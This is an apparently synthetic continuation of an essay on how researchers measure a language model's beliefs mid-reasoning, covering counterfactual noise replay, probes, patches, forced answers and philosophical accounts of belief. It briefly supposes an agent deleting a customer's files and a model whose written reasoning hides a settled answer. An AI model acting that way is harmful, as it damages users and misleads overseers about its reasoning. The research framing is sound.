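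Gumbel noise isn't an obviously correct choice either. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a case with three outcomes, where the intervention makes the observed outcome impossible and gives the other two outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Causal models that fit every measurable probability can put the counterfactual chance of the 0.6 outcome anywhere from 0 to 1. Gumbel noise puts it at 0.65, which Lally and colleagues find unreasonable because that outcome could have happened in the original run and didn't, so the observation shouldn't make it more likely.

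We can't observe the random factors behind Ann's headache, but a language model's random draws come from software that we can inspect. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) builds a Gumbel sampler into two open models and saves the state of the random number generator at every token, so that the actual noise can be reused. In the two-token example, we would know that U was 0.55 and that this run would have switched to B. The figure of 0.83 only reflects our uncertainty about U.

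But this knowledge is about the sampler. Two servers could run the same weights on the same text with different samplers. Their activations, forced-answer probabilities and continuation distributions would all match, but what a given run would have said after an edit could differ between them. Nothing in the model accounts for that difference, so the counterfactual answer can't be evidence of what the model believed.

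### Which draws count as the same?

Reusing saved noise requires matching it to tokens in the new run. If an edit makes a sentence one token longer, the old noise for token 50 could go to the new token 50 or to token 51, which now fills the same role. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the random seed isn't enough when the inputs differ in length. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026), a paper on training models with shared noise, reports that its first version counted calls to the sampler, so when the serving software interrupted a request, the counter reset and the noise no longer lined up.

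In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) study agents that reason, search a collection of documents and then answer. They label each piece of noise by turn, line and position within the line, so if one line changes length, the noise lines up again at the start of the next. This is a sensible choice, but it defines what "the same luck" means, and another labelling could give a different counterfactual.

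Pona and colleagues object to any matching by token. In their example, an agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual game, it meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. The same would happen on a multiple-choice question if the researcher reordered the options. Pona and colleagues propose holding the meaning of the choice fixed, which requires someone to specify which meanings matter.

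Two runs may soon diverge even when their sampling noise is perfectly matched. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and reused the same noise. The story stayed the same for a few sentences, but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. With fresh noise, it diverged after a few words. Across 4,000 edited replies to ordinary questions, reusing the noise also kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

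Surio and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well this works. If the edit shifts the next-token probabilities by at most ε at each of L positions, the two texts are identical with probability at least

((1 − ε) / (1 + ε))ᴸ.

For a shift of 1% over 100 tokens, this lower bound is about 14%. Over the 4,208 tokens of an average trace in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, it is almost zero. The true figure may be much higher, but the bound is too low to guarantee that a small edit will leave the rest of a long trace unchanged.

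### What counterfactual importance claims

In Pearl's terms, Bogdan and colleagues' counterfactual importance measures the effect of an intervention, because the continuations with and without the sentence use separate random draws. It is an average over continuations, so it doesn't show whether a particular trace would have ended differently without the sentence.

When the effect is large, the distinction between one run and many possible runs hardly matters. In the multiplication example, 88% of continuations reach 391 after "17 × 3 = 51", and 8% do after a different sentence. Of the 88 runs in every 100 that succeed with the correct product, at most 8 could also have succeeded after the other sentence. So at least 80 of the 88, or 91%, depended on the correct product, regardless of the sampler.

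A sentence can have little or no importance by this measure and still change the answer in many individual runs. Suppose 60% of continuations reach 391 with the sentence and 60% without it, so its importance is zero. The share of successful traces that would have failed without the sentence could still be anything from none to two thirds, depending on how outcomes with and without it pair up in each run. The importance stays at zero as long as the sentence helps as often as it hurts.

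Shared noise also helps when estimating averages. Surio and colleagues prove that pairs of runs with the same noise give the same average effect as independent pairs, but with less random variation. The variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is their measure of how strongly the paired outcomes are correlated. If ρ were 0.75, the standard error for comparing two sets of 100 continuations would drop from about 7 percentage points to about 3.5.

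In Surio and colleagues' experiments, shared noise reduced the percentage of decisions credited in the wrong direction, such as a helpful search counted as harmful, from 21.7% to 6.9%. Agents trained this way were 2.4 and 2.2 percentage points more accurate than agents trained with an earlier method that used independent noise and generated about as many tokens. They also chose more carefully which decisions to test, so shared noise may not explain the whole gain.

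A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its tendencies, and resampling measures those directly. Someone investigating an incident may want the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in that particular run if something had been different. Oberst and Sontag compare this to a malpractice case, where the court asks whether the patient would have been harmed without the doctor's mistake.

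Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in 3% of runs when its instructions contain an ambiguous line, and in 1% of runs when they don't. Across many runs, the line adds only 2 percentage points to the risk. But a customer whose files were deleted in a run with the line present wants to know whether the line caused that deletion. The chance that it did is at least two thirds, because at most one in three such deletions would have happened without the line.

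To say more, the investigator would have to replay the run with its saved noise, and the agent's surroundings would have to behave as they did before. Surio and colleagues can rely on this because their search tool and grader always give the same output for the same input. A run in which the agent emailed a person would be much harder to replay.

The replay could also be misleading. Deletions are rare, so if removing a line misaligns the later random draws, the files will survive about 97% of the time even when the line has no effect on the risk. Removing a harmless greeting might seem to prevent the deletion just as well. The investigator should therefore also replay the run with several irrelevant edits, and resample with and without the ambiguous line, before concluding that the line caused the deletion.

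## When does a reading count as a belief?

Replaying a run with its saved noise can show what a model would have written after an edit, but whether the model believed any of it depends on what a belief is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a state inside a model should meet before researchers call it a belief.

Researchers look inside a language model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can learn how likely someone thinks rain is by paying them under a rule that rewards honest estimates, but a language model can't receive the money and may have no use for it. However, researchers can read and change every number in a model, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain.

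### Four standards

To count as accurate, a reading must be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, so a state that is usually wrong is a poor candidate for a belief. But many other properties coincide with truth in any given set of questions. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%.

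To be coherent, the readings should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and they should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A method that reads the model's belief in two separate sentences should also work on the two joined by "and".

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, a probe trained on cities would reveal nothing about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated.

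Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, in the way a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then chooses the newspaper, that choice is evidence of use.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The table shows how the standards apply to the four readings.

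| Reading | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Testable against known answers | Testable by rewording the question | Testable, though suffixes differ by task | Open, since any route to the answer counts |
| Continuation distribution | Tests the finished reasoning | Partly built in | Testable across tasks | Open |
| Patch effect | Testable if the patch has a predicted answer | Open without follow-up questions | Open until the same patch works on other tasks | Tested directly |
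| Probe | Testable against known answers | Testable with negations and combinations | Testable by transfer to new subjects | Open without an intervention |

Strictly, the standards apply to internal representations, which only probes and patches examine directly. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. But forced answers and continuations can still show whether the model behaves as we would expect, given the state a probe has found.

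Accuracy is hard to apply in the middle of a trace because it is unclear what the model should know by then. A model that has only planned to split 17 × 23 can't be expected to know the product, so a wrong forced answer at that point doesn't count against the method. Once the model has written 340, it is fairer to ask for 17 × 20. Judging probes by accuracy can also favor the wrong one. When Kirin's model was about to answer incorrectly, his probe usually pointed to the correct option, so it was wrong about the model even though it was accurate about the logic puzzle. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point for finding false ones, but a researcher who wants to know what a model currently thinks may need to find the false ones first.

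Continuation distributions meet part of the coherence standard automatically. Each continuation ends in one answer, so the answers' shares add up to 1 even if the model is incoherent. When the model is forced to choose among four options, the probabilities of the four letters also add up to 1 once the researcher rescales them. To test the model's coherence, the researcher has to ask separate questions whose answers could contradict each other, such as whether the product is 391 and whether it is even.

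A patch would be more informative if the researcher also asked about something that follows from the new answer. For example, if a patch changes the model's answer from 391 to 408, the researcher could ask whether the product is odd or even. If the model still outputs "odd", the patch has changed the number it gives but not what it infers about the product.

Patching is the best of the four methods for testing use, but a model can use a number without believing that it is the answer. Suppose the model works out 17 × 23 by computing 17 × 25 = 425 and planning to subtract 34. A patch at the 425 would change the final answer, and a badly timed suffix might even produce 425 as the forced answer, but 425 is only a step toward 391. To distinguish a belief from a supposition or an intermediate value, we need to know what the model does with the number next.

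### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers think the inner workings matter only because of the behaviour they support. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts are people disposed to act and feel in certain ways, whatever in their brains produces those dispositions. He argues that believing something is likewise just having the right pattern of dispositions.

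His full account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. For machines, he defines a thinner notion that leaves these out and writes it "belief*". A language model might have the belief* that P if:

- it consistently says P when asked directly
- it often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know
- it draws the obvious conclusions from P when they matter
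- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday practice gives us a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs to language models, provided we understand belief in a way that doesn't require consciousness.

Schwitzgebel thought in early 2025 that models generally fell short of his conditions, except on common knowledge such as the capital of France. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then said that element 27 was iron, then listed element 27 as cobalt and changed its answer to cobalt. Later models are less likely to make this mistake, but the reply shows why one answer isn't enough to establish what a model believes. A researcher who stopped the model after its first sentence would have recorded "iron"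 instead of "cobalt".

A forced answer tests only the first condition, and usually with only one wording of the question. A model that gives 391 a probability of 30% at the end of the plan fails even that condition. After the computation, it may answer 391 however the question is worded, reject 381, say that the product is odd, and check the result by dividing 391 by 17. On a dispositional account, it would then have a belief* that the product is 391.

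On Schwitzgebel's account, it matters little whether the model had already added 340 and 51 by the end of the prefix. If it reliably adds them whenever someone asks, it has the disposition to answer 391. Forced answers are therefore more relevant to his account than to a search for a stored representation.

The dispositions belong to the model together with its prefix, because the same weights may answer 381 in a fresh conversation. They also hold only when other things are equal, so a missing response doesn't always rule out the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but doesn't dare say so. A clumsy suffix might similarly excuse a wrong forced answer, but the researcher needs independent evidence that the suffix caused the error, such as better answers with other suffixes. Otherwise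 the researcher could excuse any failure, and the account would predict nothing.

Partway through a trace, a model often meets some of the conditions and fails others. Schwitzgebel regards such cases in people as in-between believing, where neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" fits well. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, say the main argument for his account is that it can explain these cases. If a model gives different answers when two suffixes are added to the same prefix, a dispositionalist can describe exactly when it gives each answer, and there may be nothing more to discover about which one it "really" believes.

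### Belief as a representation

The more common view among philosophers of mind is that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, which must be available for drawing conclusions and choosing what to do. On this view, two people could give the same answer to a question even if only one of them had the belief before being asked.

On this view, what a model believes after writing 340 and 51 depends on when it adds them. If the activations in the prefix already represent 391, the model may believe the product is 391. If it adds them while processing the suffix, the belief begins after the cut. A forced answer of 391 fits both cases, so we need a probe on the prefix to look for the representation and a patch to test whether the model uses it.

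At the end of the plan, the representation that drives the output may be of the next step, which is closer to an intention than to a belief about the product. A model can therefore be partway through well-organised reasoning about a question without having any belief about its answer. We would readily say the same of a person halfway through a long calculation.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key requirements of several theories of what makes a state a representation. But even if a model represents numbers and cities, not every number it represents is a belief, as the 425 in the rounded multiplication shows.

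"Currently" is ambiguous too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes an occurrent belief, which is at the front of someone's mind, from a standing belief, which is stored and can be brought to mind. A model that memorised 17 × 23 in training could have a standing belief that the product is 391 throughout the trace, even while its activations represent only the next multiplication. The suffix would elicit the memorised answer, so the forced answer would reveal what the model had stored but little about what it was working on when interrupted.

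### States that aim at truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question whether a model's representations of the world, however rich, are beliefs. They argue that a false belief is defective even if it is useful, and that this standard doesn't apply to other representations. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake, but imagining it isn't.

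In a model trained only to predict text, the function of internal states is to help predict the next token, so a false representation that does this well fulfills its function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because being true may then become part of the states' function.

Hofweber and colleagues consider the objection that human feedback rewards what the raters believe, which may be false. Training on problems with checkable answers largely avoids this, but as Korbak and colleagues note, it rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the trace. If we apply Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning to a model trained this way, the state behind its final answer could be a belief, while the intermediate states would only have to be useful for reaching that answer, so the 425 in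 the rounded multiplication wouldn't be defective for being the wrong product.

That inference may be premature. A wrong intermediate result usually leads to a wrong final answer, so the training also favours correct intermediate results. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what makes truth the standard for a state.

Their account also creates a problem for measurement. They say that training on true text gives a model's states the right function if someone selected the text for its truth, but not if the text was true by accident. Two models could then have identical weights and give identical forced answers, yet only one would have beliefs. No probe or patch could tell them apart, because they would differ only in how people made them.

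For models that can have beliefs, the paper defines credence, or strength of belief, from the model's answer to "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. The formula ignores every other reply. If we ask the question in the middle of a trace, this is a kind of forced answer. With one wording for yes and one for no, it has the same form as the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to find when a model commits, on a different scale:

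cr(p) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵟ).

The definition therefore has the same weakness: the credence can be high even if the model would almost never say yes or no. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the definition to what a model reveals by answering, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

These credences can be incoherent, unlike the shares in a continuation distribution. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the product is 391 and 0.6 that it isn't. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the product is 391, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Lowering both credences by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, lowers the score to 0.405. If the product is something else, the same change lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.605. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way. The philosopher James Joyce argues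 on these grounds that anything that aims at truth should have coherent credences.

### Tests that change what they test

All three accounts have to deal with the possibility that a question alters the state it is meant to reveal. Philosophers face the same problem when they define dispositions such as fragility by the result of a test, for example by calling a glass fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample to this kind of definition that C. B. Martin published in 1994. A dead electrical wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. If we touch the wire with a conductor, current flows, which suggests that the wire was already live even though it was dead until we touched it.

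Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. An electro-fink is a machine that makes a dead wire live as soon as anything touches it, so testing the wire by touch would wrongly suggest that it was already live. In reverse, the machine cuts the power to a live wire as soon as anything touches it, and the same test would wrongly suggest that the wire was already dead.

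A suffix acts like the electro-fink if the model has written 340 and 51 but adds them only when the suffix arrives. The suffix then produces the state that the experiment was meant to detect. This is a realistic worry because Brauer and colleagues, in their work on filler tokens, saw intermediate values appear in the activations only at the point where the model had to answer.

Lewis also describes a glass that is fragile because of one property. If struck, it would lose that property and immediately gain another that makes it fragile in a different way. The glass breaks as expected, but not because of the property that made it fragile before. A model might likewise hold 391 in its prefix but, when the suffix arrives, recompute the product from the question instead of using the stored value. The forced answer would match what the model held, but only by luck.

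The reversed electro-fink is a poor analogy for forced answers. Adding a suffix leaves the prefix's activations unchanged, so it can only prevent the model from using the information there. Philosophers call this masking, and their standard example is a fragile glass that survives a blow because of its packing material. If a suffix makes a model repeat the 340 it has just written, the 391 may still be present but masked. A patch or a steering vector can overwrite the activation that carried the answer, which is much closer to cutting the power, as the reversed electro-fink does.

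A suffix can also create the answer it is meant to reveal. Lewis imagines a Styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates Styrofoam and tears the dish apart when he hears the sound. The dish breaks if struck, but it isn't fragile. The suffix may likewise have created the forced answer "D" that Mo and colleagues' model gave to a question without lettered options.

Lewis adds a condition to repair the definition. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property that, *if the glass kept it for long enough*, would combine with the blow to break the glass. This handles the electro-fink because the dead wire has no such property before anyone touches it. *Minkish dispositions* argues that Lewis's analysis also fails.

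Even if Lewis's definition works for wires, it doesn't settle what a forced answer shows. The activations for 340 and 51 are internal properties that the model keeps, and they combine with the suffix to produce 391. The definition therefore counts the model as disposed to answer 391 before it has added the two numbers. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can accept that, but a representationalist still needs to know whether the model already represented 391.

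Lewis also assumes that things that are exactly alike inside have the same dispositions. Two copies of one prefix have identical activations, so whatever the model held at the end of the prefix, it held in both. If one suffix then gives 391 and another gives 340, the difference must come from the suffixes. Some philosophers would respond that the model has two narrower dispositions, one to give 391 after the first suffix and one to give 340 after the second. This is true, but neither looks much like a belief about the product.

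Researchers can check for the electro-fink problem by lengthening the suffix with filler tokens and measuring the probability of 391 again. If the probability rises, that would suggest the model was still working out the answer after the cut. Finding no rise would be weaker evidence against the problem, since the model might have finished the addition within the original suffix.

### Stability across wordings, steps and contexts

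If a model holds a belief, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. For example, "What is 17 × 23?" and "What do you get if you multiply 23 by 17?" should get the same answer at a given point in the trace. Herrmann and Levinstein count this consistency as part of coherence. Mo and colleagues' two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time early in the trace, which is evidence against a settled belief at those points, with the caveat that the baseline is missing. The test is fair only if the wordings mean the same thing, which they don't if one suffix could mean either "the result of this step" or "the final answer".

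A model's beliefs don't have to stay the same from one step to the next, because reasoning is supposed to change them. If a model working out 17 × 23 corrects 17 × 3 = 41 to 51, its answer should change from 381 to 391. Frequent changes therefore aren't evidence that the model lacks beliefs. It is more useful to check whether each change has a reason in the text, such as a corrected product. Adding an irrelevant step shouldn't change the answer.

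The usual theory of belief change is hard to apply to a model multiplying two numbers. On that theory, when someone learns E, their new probability for a claim should equal their old probability for the claim given E. But the model learns nothing new about the world as it multiplies. Strictly, the rules of probability require certainty about every arithmetical truth from the start, so a credence of 0.3 that the product is 391 already violates them, as do people doing sums. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open which standards should apply over time. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the rules for updating don't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model.

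A belief should also be stable across contexts, such as a new conversation or the same conversation after several unrelated turns, but how stable depends on where the belief came from. A model that learned the capital of France in training should give the same answer in every ordinary conversation. A model that worked out 391 in one trace has no memory of it in the next, so we shouldn't expect the answer to carry over. Within the same conversation, the answer should still persist after an unrelated question.

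Models don't always show this kind of stability. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) call a trait stationary if it stays consistent over an interaction and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. If a model's truthfulness is reflective, a few false answers early in a conversation could make later false answers more likely, even on subjects it knows well. A forced answer would then partly measure the pattern of earlier answers.

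Ward and colleagues inferred beliefs from question answering alone and warn that this gives a narrow view that may not generalise. In one experiment, they asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that said yes to the first two and no to the third counted as incoherent. Asking linked questions like these at several points in a trace would test coherence and stability together.

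### Predictable changes of mind

*Martingale Score* measures one way in which beliefs can change badly, the entrenchment that shows when a current belief predicts the direction of the next change. The researchers fit a straight line through many reasoning steps,

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error,

and use the estimated slope, β₁, as the score. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. If the score is 0.1, a step that starts from a belief of 0.8 raises it by 0.02 more, on average, than a step that starts from 0.6.

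The study covered forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Six models reasoned step by step under three prompts, which gave 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. The three exceptions were all paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing view, which one would expect to produce the most entrenchment.

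The slope can't detect every predictable change. If each step raised every belief by 0.05, the slope would be zero, although anyone could predict the next change. A positive slope can also come from excessive caution at the start, since a model that begins too close to 0.5 should move further in the direction it leans. For forecasts, larger scores went with less accurate predictions, which counts against this more favourable explanation. The paper doesn't establish the same link for paper decisions.

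The more basic problem is that these beliefs belong to a judge model, usually GPT-4o. The researchers gave the judge each trace and asked it to put a probability on the answer after every step, "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". The judge also gave a rating before seeing any of the reasoning, which the prompt calls the judge's own initial belief. The numbers therefore measure how convincing the text is to the judge. The researchers acknowledge that they use "belief" loosely and study what models express instead of what they hold internally.

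The judge's rating reflects its own answer to the question, whereas Boppana and colleagues' monitor had to predict the model's choice. If DeepSeek-R1 is certain from the start but writes as if it were weighing the options, the judge's rating may climb gradually while a probe's reading stays above 90%. If the judge can already answer the question, its rating may hardly move even when the model's belief changes.

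Two human evaluators did the same task as GPT-4o on about 20 problems each, and their ratings agreed well with its ratings (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). This shows that different readers find the same passages convincing, but not that the ratings match anything inside the model that wrote the passages.

The judge also received all the steps of a trace at once and was told to base each rating only on the text up to that step. If knowing the ending shifts its early ratings even slightly towards that ending, high ratings will tend to come before further rises, and the score will be positive without any entrenchment. Random errors lower the score, because a rating that is too high by chance usually falls at the next step. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove the first problem.

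Researchers could calculate the same score from forced answers, but it might have the opposite sign. Mo and colleagues' models often gave a placeholder answer early in a trace and dropped it later. If a model gives these placeholders with high confidence, high readings will tend to be followed by drops, making the slope negative. Forced answering could then make the model's beliefs appear prone to reversal, even if a judge reading the same traces rated them as entrenched.
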